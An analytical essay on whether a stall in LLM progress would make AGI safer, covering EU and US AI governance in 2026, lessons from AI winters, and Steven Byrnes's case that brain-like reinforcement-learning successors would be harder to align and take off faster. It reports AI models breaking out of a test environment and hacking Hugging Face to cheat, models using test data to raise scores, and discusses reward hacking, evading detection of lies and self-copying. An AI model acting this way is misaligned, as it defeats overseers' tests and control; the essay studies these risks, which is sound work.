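Assuming equal effort every year may make the stall look worse than it is. At s = 0.3, the stall would break even if the field grew by only about 4% a year, because more work would be done late in the delay. With growth of 20% a year, the last three years would contain more than twice as much work as the first ten, so the stall would produce more useful work even if nothing transferred. That growth might not continue if LLMs visibly failed. It would also help less with research whose steps must be done in order, because a larger field would still have only three years with the successor.

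Three years may be optimistic as well. The company that finds the missing ability might keep it secret, and researchers elsewhere might be slow to accept that an unfamiliar design was the one that mattered. If researchers had only one year instead of three, useful preparation at s = 0.3 would fall from 7.8 years to 6.4.

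## Would governments and other institutions use the time?

A change of paradigm could make much alignment research obsolete, but preparations by governments and other institutions might be less affected. An inspector's right to examine a company's models doesn't depend on how those models work, and neither does a hospital's plan for running without computers. If institutions used a stall to make these preparations, the delay could lower the risk even if alignment researchers had to start again.

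For governance to mature, governments would first need legal power to examine AI systems and to stop a dangerous release or training run. They would also need tests that have proved reliable and technical staff who can use that power without relying on the company's claims. Since a system built in one country can endanger all the others, governments would need international agreements and a way to verify compliance. Hospitals, power grids and laboratories would need defenses that work even when an AI company's safeguards fail.

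OpenAI has itself proposed some of this, in a plan described by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The plan would write recent state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced models, and prepare the country's computing, biodefense and cybersecurity for serious emergencies. It doesn't include an international agreement.

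### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why governments find it hard to control a technology at the right time. While a technology is new, people can easily change how it develops, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads. By the time people know the harm, companies and customers depend on the technology, and control has become "costly and slow".

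During a stall, LLMs would move from the early side of this dilemma to the late side. Officials would learn much more about what LLMs do, but more businesses would rely on them, and the companies that make them would have more money and political support. European regulators already face resistance from the US government when they act against established American technology companies. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google, President Trump warned that the European Union would pay "a very big price", as the journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

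Meanwhile, the successor to LLMs would still be at an early stage. Once it appeared, companies that had grown rich on LLMs could sell it to their existing customers, so people might have only a short time when they could both see the new technology and easily steer it.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. The EU's AI Act partly fits that advice. Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can change that number without a new law. The Commission's guidelines also treat the ability to produce language, images or video as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A successor to language models that could run a laboratory but not write might not show that sign, so officials would have to notice the gap and revise the guidelines.

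### Europe's law took effect on schedule

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used an LLM. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Companies' duties under those rules began a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

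The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also interview employees and shut a company out of the European market, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). The rules cover some of the dangers that matter most here, including loss of human control. Companies with the most advanced models must take measures against it, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

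Shortly before the powers took effect, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did it to cheat on the test they were taking (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during testing. Lawmakers had set the August date two years before these incidents, so the new powers are the clearest evidence from 2026 that institutions can use time to build capacity even without a crisis.

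The AI Office has been slower to hire the staff it needs to use those powers. In 2025 it had more than 125 employees and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In July 2026 it had 145, about 15 fewer than that plan implied. Joana Soares reports that 38 of them work on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to help with enforcement, but those posts depend on the 2027 budget.

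Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office "significantly underresourced" and says that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Growing from the safety team's 38 people to 160 by then would require an increase of about 43% a year. A stall could make the target easier to reach in time, but only if the EU kept paying for new posts.

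National governments have done worse. They enforce many of the Act's rules on AI systems, and each had until August 2025 to set up a single point of contact for this work. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The EU has also postponed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and similar duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. These rules have little to do with AGI, so postponing them hardly changes the risk of catastrophe. But it is a warning that extra time may be wasted, because a later deadline lets everyone put off preparing.

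### The United States improvised

American policy has been less consistent. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's administration wanted to avoid hindering the industry. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners.

On June 2 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under the framework, companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. One clause states that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

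The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that several of the order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. The government was restarting work it had dropped 16 months earlier. The Research Service also found that the order provided no new money and that its voluntary design would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

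Officials needed the framework before it was ready. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the decision partly to a disagreement about a perceived jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreign users, but the controls forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from all public use. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

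Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together work like a licensing system. He says the administration now sets the standards for a model, decides who gets early access and chooses when the public can have it. The Center leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

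The administration rejects this description. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The law also supports the view that no licensing system exists. Just Security, a legal forum, argued that a mandatory system would need authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt to run one without that authority.

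Both accounts can be true. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The legal form matters a great deal for a long delay, because a licensing law would stay in force until Congress repealed it, while informal pressure lasts only as long as officials care about the subject and leaves the next administration little to build on. In October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models it covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

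Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blames the improvisation on earlier complacency. PYMNTS quotes him telling Politico that dismissing the risks had meant "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". Khan isn't neutral, and he overstates the case, since the government already had agreements to examine new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the dates support his main point. American officials had more than a year between the two orders, and at the end still had to invent a test for hacking ability. They didn't use the time because they didn't think the danger was close, and a stall would give their successors a better reason to think the same.

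### What made governments act

| Measure | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Mythos and Fable | Announcement of Mythos, April 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months |
| EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5.3 years |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Proposal of the AI Act, April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6.6 and 7.3 years |
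| International Atomic Energy Agency | First atomic bombs, 1945 | 1957 | 12 years |
| Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy ozone | First scientific warning, 1974 | 1987 | 13 years |

By these examples, a stall of five to ten years could be long enough for one major law if lawmakers started promptly, but it would probably be too short for a treaty that began from nothing. Governments have signed statements on AI safety since a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, but those statements don't oblige any country to let others inspect its AI projects. A two-year delay would mainly help measures that were already well under way.

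The ozone treaty shows how years of waiting and a sudden shock can together lead governments to act. Chemists published a warning about ozone loss in 1974, but governments agreed on limits only after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The discovery of the hole might not have been enough by itself. Two months before the report, diplomats had signed a convention on how countries would cooperate on the problem, which gave them an existing agreement to attach the limits to.

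The record from 2026 fits this pattern. A demonstration of hacking ability led to the American order, and a product launch led to the export controls. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, says the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents turned the containment of AI agents from a theoretical question into an urgent one "in a matter of weeks". Arnold wants companies to be legally required to report such incidents. Of these examples, only the EU's powers took effect on a scheduled date. But European officials then had a law to apply to the incidents, while American officials had been improvising rules since June. Extra years seem most useful when governments use them to prepare for the next shock.

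Shocks also influence what governments prepare for. The American order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so it might not cover a successor that was dangerous because it could design biological viruses or manipulate people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Joana Soares that regulators should start with areas such as cyber risk but shouldn't ignore biological threats or loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred. Reacting late can be acceptable when people can repair the damage. Congress passed its main banking reform in 2010, after the financial crisis had pushed unemployment to 10%, and the economy recovered. If people lost control of an AGI, legislators might not be able to repair the damage afterward.

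A duty to report new designs would be especially valuable in a stall, because the stall could end inside one company without anyone else knowing. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that much of the best information about the automation of AI research stays inside companies, which could leave governments unprepared for a sudden acceleration. News of a successor paradigm could also stay hidden this way. In the earlier example of a nine-year delay in which 30% of alignment work on LLMs carries over, researchers' useful preparation would rise from 6.4 years to 9.2 if they learned of the successor five years before AGI instead of one.

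### Would anyone still be paying attention?

AI has been through two long slumps, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had failed to deliver what researchers had promised, and the government ended its support at most universities. American military funding shrank at about the same time. Funding recovered in the early 1980s, partly because Japan had announced a program to build intelligent computers and partly because of expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. These systems proved expensive to maintain, the market for specialized AI machines collapsed in 1987, and funding fell again. Many researchers changed fields or stopped calling their work AI.

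During those AI winters, there was no large AI safety field to damage. Today's field depends heavily on donors with wealth in AI companies, but it has survived the loss of a major funder before. The Future Fund closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the number of safety researchers kept growing. However, ChatGPT came out the same month, so that growth is weak evidence about how the field would cope if interest in AI fell.

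Public money also depends on attention. The European budget could leave out the AI Office's 38 new posts. In the United States, Trump's order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that coordinates repairs to software flaws. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for it.

The comparison with AI winters has a serious weakness, though. In the 1970s few people outside laboratories used AI, so governments had little to regulate once the promises failed. In a stall, a great many people would go on using LLMs, which could still break into computer networks, and new incidents would keep reminding officials that AI can be dangerous.

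Regulators could also learn from overseeing current LLMs how to get access to a model, what companies tend to leave out of their documents, and whether threatening a fine changes what companies do. Touzet expects the first three to six months of European enforcement to "set the tone for years". A regulator that had spent a decade testing LLMs and ordering changes would be much better prepared for a successor to LLMs than one created the year before AGI.

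However, officials can pay close attention to AI while giving very little thought to AGI. Much of what the EU began enforcing in August concerns labels on chatbots and deepfakes. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service describes a shift in focus from safety, such as giving AI human values, to security, such as protecting it from cyberattacks. An agency could grow every year during a stall and still not know how to test a system for hidden goals.

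Attention would probably fall most if LLMs visibly collapsed. That kind of stall might also be short, so a successor could arrive while governments were still cutting budgets.

### The cost of warning too early

Ord worries in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people who warn about AI will lose influence if many years pass without the upheaval they described. He expects some of this to happen in 2027, because many journalists reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction, although its writers meant it as an illustration. Even people with good forecasts can lose influence this way. If transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving within five years, as Ord thinks, someone who campaigns as though it will arrive by then has a four in five chance of looking wrong.

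Some loss of trust would be fair. Suppose a listener finds two forecasters equally believable. One gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other gives it 10%. If 2030 passes without AGI, the chance that the first forecaster's view was the right one falls from 50% to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 36%.

The listener should therefore take that forecaster's dates less seriously. But a missed date is hardly any evidence about how risky AGI would be if it arrived, and an official who stops preparing because of one has confused the timing of AGI with its risk.

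Governments have let preparations lapse after a threat proved milder than they feared. The United States used up much of its emergency stock of respirator masks in the 2009 flu pandemic, which killed far fewer people than many experts had expected. When COVID-19 arrived more than ten years later, the country still had not fully replaced them.

Saying nothing is also risky, because AGI might come early. Ord compares a government that ignores this possibility to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He advises people to give a wide range of dates and to avoid statements that will seem discredited if AGI takes a long time. They could also tie their proposals to what AI systems can do instead of to years. For example, a rule requiring inspectors to examine any system able to do most of an AI researcher's job would still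 make sense in 2040 if no such system existed before then.

### A different world

A long delay would also change who makes the decisions. If a stall moved AGI from 2030 to 2037, Americans would vote in two more presidential elections before it arrived. Ord imagines transformative AI arriving in 2035 and lists other things that could be different by then. Today's leading AI companies might have gone bankrupt when a bubble burst, and others might have taken the lead. China might have invaded Taiwan, depriving the West of its largest source of chips. American limits on chip exports might have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry. Unemployment might have passed 10%, which could make voters support AI rules that seem impossible today.

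Some of these changes would make AGI safer and others would make it more dangerous. Random change tends to bring conditions closer to what is usual, so it would probably help if today's conditions are worse than usual and hurt if they are better. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, told *The New York Times* in September 2026 that "there are no adults in this room" (quoted in Parekh 2026, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*). Anyone who thinks this poorly of the people now in charge has some reason to want them replaced. But the heads of several leading AI companies openly discuss the risk of catastrophe, and their replacements might not.

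Some of the change would come from deliberate work. Ord says that projects such as founding a research field or training students have little effect in three years but can have a large one in ten. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", a term Ord didn't understand. Hundreds of people now work in that field, and governments compete for their advice. Projects like this add a predictable benefit to a long delay, but only if people start them before they know how long the delay will be.

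Ord also recommends giving less weight to plans that fit the details of today's politics. An informal understanding between one administration and three companies could become worthless after an election or a bankruptcy, while trained inspectors and published tests would still be useful to later governments and companies.

### Institutions that can absorb a shock

The strongest case for spending the time on institutions comes from people who don't assume LLMs will stall. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit the pace of that transformation. They agree that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but object to treating the status quo as the goal.

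Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may soon discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to know whether testing could become faster without becoming less safe, whereas some people stop at the slow trials and conclude that AI won't change much. On this view, a stall is useful to the extent that institutions reform during it, so an agency that survived for ten years without reforming would have gained very little.

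They also want resilience to become central, and call it the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely only on aligning the models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. Trump's order includes a modest version of this idea. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get tools to defend their computers.

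Work on resilience should remain useful after a change of AI paradigm to a greater extent than most alignment research. A repaired flaw in a hospital's software stays repaired whether the attacker is a person, an LLM or its successor. Vaccine factories and manual controls for a power grid would also keep their value. Countries can build these defenses without knowing when AGI will arrive or what it will look like.

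Slow institutions don't hold back every danger, however. A hospital may take years to adopt a new AI tool, but the attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face didn't depend on anyone adopting them. An AGI that became far more capable within months might find weaknesses that nobody had thought to protect. Resilience would help more against a system only somewhat better than people, because each blocked route would slow it down and give operators another chance to notice it. The defenses would also need constant upkeep. A hospital that secured its network in the second year of a stall and then cut its security budget could be as exposed by the ninth year as one that had never secured its network.

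## Would the AI that replaces LLMs be harder to make safe?

A stall would change which kind of AI arrives as well as when, so the world could be worse off even with ten extra years to prepare if the new kind is more dangerous. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks it would be more dangerous. He firmly expects LLMs to fall short of AGI, and when pressed for a number, he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 90%.

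Byrnes used to say that LLMs would "plateau", but he withdrew the word in June 2026 because a program can keep improving and still lack something. Each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, but no version will take over the world. He thinks LLMs may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that matter, which is a stall in the sense used here.

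He is annoyed when people find this forecast comforting. The case for worrying about AI is older than LLMs and doesn't depend on them. He would be slightly less worried if he came to believe that LLMs were enough for AGI. He still wants AGI to come later, because alignment researchers are making progress but are nowhere near ready. He thinks any given kind of AGI is safer the later it arrives, but that a stall in LLMs would lead to a more dangerous kind.

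### Habits copied from people

Byrnes expects the successor to be "brain-like AGI", meaning AI that uses the same learning methods as the human brain, not a copy of anyone's brain. Such a system would learn a model of the world, use it to predict the results of possible actions, and choose the plans with the highest expected reward. The most similar existing system is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned on its own to play chess, Go and Atari games.

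His argument starts from the question of how an AI manages to do anything difficult. Random actions would almost never build a company or prove a theorem, so something must explain why the system finds the rare actions that work. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that only two explanations hold up in practice. Either the system imitates people who already know what to do, or it searches for whatever actions bring about a result it wants. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

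LLMs mostly imitate people by writing the word they predict a person would write next. Human brains can't turn predictions directly into actions like this, because predicting the sound of someone's voice is a different task from moving one's own throat. People copy others only when they want to, so a teenager is more likely to take up skateboarding if someone she admires does it than if someone she despises does. An LLM copies people without wanting anything, and since most people who write kindly aren't secretly plotting against the reader, an LLM that copies them probably isn't either. Byrnes therefore agrees with the optimists that today's LLMs are mostly as nice as they seem.

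Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, uses a partly invented example to show how much of an LLM's ability comes from imitation. An untrained network might produce the correct proof of a difficult theorem with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning and other later training raise it to 30%. Pretraining therefore contributes 156 doublings of the probability, and later training contributes about eight. But counting doublings favors pretraining, since many of those 156 only get the network from gibberish to English. The last eight turn a model that almost never finds the proof into one that often does. They also come from training that rewards success however the model achieves it.

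An AI that learned only from rewards would not pick up kind habits by copying people. Byrnes asks readers to imagine a person with no social instincts who sees a man waiting in line for ice cream. The observer learns that people who stand in line get ice cream, and will join the line if he wants some, but he doesn't learn that he *ought* to wait his turn. Most people would also feel some pull to fit in, because evolution built social drives into the brain's reward system. Without such drives, an AI could understand human feelings very well but treat them only as useful information.

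Developers would therefore have to put the right drives into the reward themselves, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how. Rewards are computer code, and a system may find ways to score well that its programmers never intended, as the racing agent did. Rewards based on human feedback work tolerably for LLMs because developers use them only to nudge habits that the model already has. If they push too hard, the model finds harmless nonsense that scores well, such as printing the word "bean" over and over. Developers could also use human feedback for a brain-like system, but it has no earlier habits to nudge, so the reward must build all of its behavior. If the system found a flaw in the scoring, it could exploit it with competent plans instead of nonsense.

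Human feedback also can't distinguish honesty from lies that people miss. Byrnes expects training to produce an AI that avoids getting caught lying, rather than one that never lies, because undetected lies will sometimes earn more reward than honesty would.

Constant learning adds another difficulty. If a brain-like system misjudges a new situation, the reward will usually correct it afterward, but that is too late if the mistake was to copy itself onto the internet or rewrite its own reward. Its goals could also drift as it learned new ideas. Developers might want a weaker, trusted AI to spot-check one decision in a thousand. But if the stronger system had spent six months building a business, the checker would need much of the knowledge it had gained in that time to judge any single decision.

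These arguments give good reasons not to assume that a brain-like AI would be friendly, but they don't show that making one friendly is very hard. Humans are some evidence that it isn't, because on Byrnes's account people are brain-like learners driven by rewards, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, which is why he studies the brain. He guesses that our genes build compassion and respect for norms through the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. Researchers could look for these mechanisms now, before anyone builds a brain-like AI. A long stall would give them time to look, though very few safety researchers work on this.

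A reader asked Byrnes whether an unknown kind of AI might just as easily be simpler to control. He replied that he was comparing LLMs with systems in which reinforcement learning has a much more central role, not with a completely unknown design. He thinks more reinforcement learning generally makes AI less safe. His argument therefore doesn't cover every possible successor to LLMs, but it does cover some of the best-known candidates. Yann LeCun's proposed systems would plan by predicting the results of their own actions, and Byrnes has argued that LeCun's published design has an unsolved alignment problem. He says the same of a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, for AI that learns mainly from its own experience.

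### Would LLMs stay friendly all the way to AGI?

The right comparison for a future brain-like AGI is the LLM-based AGI the world would get without a stall, not today's Claude. That LLM-based AGI might not behave like Claude either.

Companies now train LLMs with more and more reinforcement learning. To explain the effect, Byrnes sorts a model's behavior into three kinds: nice behavior that stays nice, nice behavior that would turn to betrayal if the chance arose, and everything else, such as rudeness and rambling. Pretraining on human text produces much more of the first kind than the second. Training on human feedback removes most of the rudeness and rambling, but it can't distinguish sincere niceness from fake, so the ratio of the first kind to the second stays the same. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then rewards success by any means, which he expects to shift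 the ratio toward treachery. He thinks developers give up some trustworthiness for each gain in ability. They can reduce the loss by fixing tests that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

In February 2026 Byrnes discussed today's agents with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Shapira said that using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had made him slightly less pessimistic. It could do work that would have taken him a weekend, and then it stopped and waited for the next instruction. Byrnes didn't dispute this, and said he would probably have underestimated what LLMs can do if asked to guess in advance. But he doesn't count Claude's good behavior as evidence about a different kind of AI.

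He says the models behave well because companies have only been "sprinkling" reinforcement learning on top of imitation. He cites a study in which a model trained this way usually gave answers that the original model would also have found within a thousand attempts, which is only about ten doublings from a single attempt. He also thinks companies have learned to limit the damage from reinforcement learning since early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

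Byrnes doubts that a sprinkling could ever be enough for AGI. Suppose a data center full of LLMs worked alone for a century, as a society of geniuses might. Their own ideas would replace most of what they had learned from people. There is no human text to learn from in fields that nobody has invented yet, so the LLMs would have to learn by keeping the ideas that led to good results. The longer this went on, the less human influence would remain. Byrnes told Shapira that companies could then have friendly LLMs or LLMs that reach AGI, "but not both".

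A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* replied that an LLM might pursue results and still keep humanlike goals, because it started as an imitation of people. People pursue results too, and they usually keep their social instincts. The commenter also asked why an LLM couldn't imitate how people learn as well as what they know. Byrnes thinks an LLM can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not well enough to apply it to a completely new subject.

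Events in 2026 support Byrnes's view that AI is moving toward seeking success by any means. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face did it to cheat on a test, and the Claude agents that secretly used test data were trying to raise a score. But these incidents also weaken the case that a stall would make matters worse, because they suggest that LLMs are already becoming more like the successor he fears.

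How much worse a stall would be therefore depends on how safe an AGI made from LLMs would have been. Suppose an optimist thinks it would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a brain-like successor 30%, while a pessimist puts the two at 80% and 90%. If each year of delay cuts the successor's remaining risk by 5%, the slower of the rates Nick Bostrom uses for the years before AGI, the stall must last about 35 years to bring the optimist's 30% down to 5%, but only a little over two years to bring the pessimist's 90% down to 80%. A stall should therefore concern people more if they trust LLMs, though they are probably less likely to worry about it.

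### How suddenly could a stall end?

Byrnes also expects the successor to have a very fast takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He thinks the successor could go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most.

First, he thinks a fairly simple learning method lies behind human intelligence. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, repeats much the same circuit about 100 million times. We have only about 25,000 genes, and they also have to describe the rest of the body. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain that evolved on the African savanna. A method this general must exist, even though decades of work haven't uncovered it.

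He then guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI. He estimates that training one from scratch would take about 2 × 10²² calculations, a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. That would cost about $13,000 at prices one of his readers quoted in 2025. That amount of computing is also one five-hundredth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, and governments that watched only the largest data centers would miss most of them.

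The last step in Byrnes's argument is that little work would separate the first impressive result from superintelligence. LLMs became useful early because they draw on human knowledge. A system that has to work everything out for itself would look unimpressive for a long time, then pass human level without slowing down. His model for this is AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which taught itself board games. Getting such a program to play like a skilled person takes a great deal of work, but making it far better than any person then takes very little. Byrnes estimates that the successor to LLMs would need between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive result to superintelligence, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions for LLMs. A single training run might even be enough.

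Each step is open to challenge. One reader pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s, a common data-center chip. Byrnes thinks the brain stores much less than that. The number of chips needed matters a great deal for regulators, who could track 1,250 much more easily than one. It matters much less for how suddenly a stall could end, since a large AI company owns far more than 1,250.

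A broader objection, which Byrnes associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that somebody would already have found a method this much better, given the profits it would bring. Byrnes concedes that such discoveries are rare, but cites a few ideas that people overlooked for years, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Those are weak comparisons, because nobody was spending billions of dollars to find them. In 2025 he also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved despite a million-dollar prize. A mathematician at Anthropic has since proved it with Claude, so LLMs might also help find a learning method that people have missed. That would count against Byrnes's view that LLMs are ordinary research aids, like search engines.

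Even if the method exists, it may arrive gradually. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to *Foom & Doom 2* that developers will have worse versions of this kind of AGI before they have a complete one. He expects them to combine the new method with LLMs, making the transition between paradigms gradual. He adds that the field's move from systems like MuZero to LLMs caused no great jump in test scores. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs something that holds progress back even after the method has started to work, and he can't see what that would be. Even if he is right that computing power wouldn't hold it back, real systems usually have faults that their inventors didn't foresee, and finding those takes time.

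### One big step or many small ones

The history of LLMs offers some evidence about how fast a successor's takeoff might be. If most progress in LLMs came from thousands of small improvements, a successor would probably need thousands of its own, and takeoff would be slow. Takeoff could be fast if most of that progress came from a few large steps.

According to one widely used estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran small experiments on the main innovations of that period and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they found in existing research but didn't test, added less than another factor of ten. Together, these gains multiply to less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

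Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The main example is the transformer, whose advantage over older recurrent networks widens with scale. That advantage kept growing as companies bought more chips, even in years when nobody improved the design. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that what looks like steady progress in algorithms may be the result of more computing power.

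Byrnes takes this as support for a fast takeoff. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which he wrote partly in response to these findings, estimates that changes to the core learning method since the transformer have improved training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less.

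| Source of the saving, in Byrnes's rough estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

The largest factor is data, as it was in Patel and Han's experiments. Byrnes argues that data wouldn't slow progress on a brain-like system, which would learn from its own experience instead of from text that people have cleaned up. But it would still need environments to learn in, and building realistic ones could take as much work as cleaning up text did, especially if it has to learn about offices and laboratories instead of board games.

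Researchers also disagree widely about the size of the gains. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* predicts that the computing needed to match an existing model will fall twentyfold over the next year, with an 80% interval from twofold to two-hundredfold. Estimates of the present rate that differ by a factor of 100 are little help in predicting takeoff under a paradigm nobody has built. Byrnes himself doesn't consider the comparison with LLMs strong evidence.

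The finding about scale also counts against part of his own scenario. If the successor resembles the transformer, its advantage might barely show in a small experiment. Discovering how good it is would then require a large computer, so an obscure group with ten chips would be unlikely to do it first.

### What the data centers would be ready for

A stall would leave plenty of large computers for this purpose. The data centers that companies build for LLMs would be an overhang of computing power, available to any method that could use it better.

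If the successor needs as much computing power as LLMs do, the overhang shortens its development, because nobody has to spend years raising money for computing capacity and building it. If it needs as little as Byrnes thinks, a lack of chips isn't delaying it even now, and the overhang instead increases the number of copies that could run. He expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs as soon as anyone knows how to make one. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the rate used earlier, a budget that could run a million copies at the start of a nine-year stall could run 38 million at the end.

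Byrnes also sees an overhang of knowledge. Neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he thinks AI developers could quickly use them once somebody understood the main principle.

The overhang would be smaller if the successor needed a different sort of chip, or if investors had lost faith in LLMs and stopped building. Otherwise it grows every year, so a delay that gives researchers more time before the new system arrives could leave them less time to study it afterward. At the slower of Bostrom's rates, a ten-year stall that ended too abruptly for anyone to study the new system would leave the world less safe than an AGI that came ten years earlier and allowed 1.3 years of study. A developer that was far ahead and kept its method secret could slow down, but Byrnes expects this to gain months at best.

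### If companies stopped scaling

In 2023 Byrnes applied this reasoning to proposals for a pause on giant training runs. He thought a pause would probably help if LLMs lead to AGI. If AGI needs a different algorithm, he thought a pause would probably backfire, because people who couldn't build larger models would put that effort into finding better methods. He called this his best guess and saw considerations on both sides. A stall in which making LLMs larger visibly stopped producing worthwhile gains could have the same effect without any law.

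The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of how limits on computing encourage better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 model under American export controls. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. However, DeepSeek found a more efficient way to make an LLM rather than a replacement for LLMs, and its most useful innovations work best at large scale. Its success is good evidence that scarcity makes engineers more efficient, but little evidence about whether scarcity leads anyone to a new paradigm.

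A pause might also slow the search for a successor by delaying better LLMs, which help with research of every kind. Byrnes gave this little weight because he expected LLMs to matter no more than other programming tools. That view is harder to accept than it was in 2023, because by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing almost half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks unaided.

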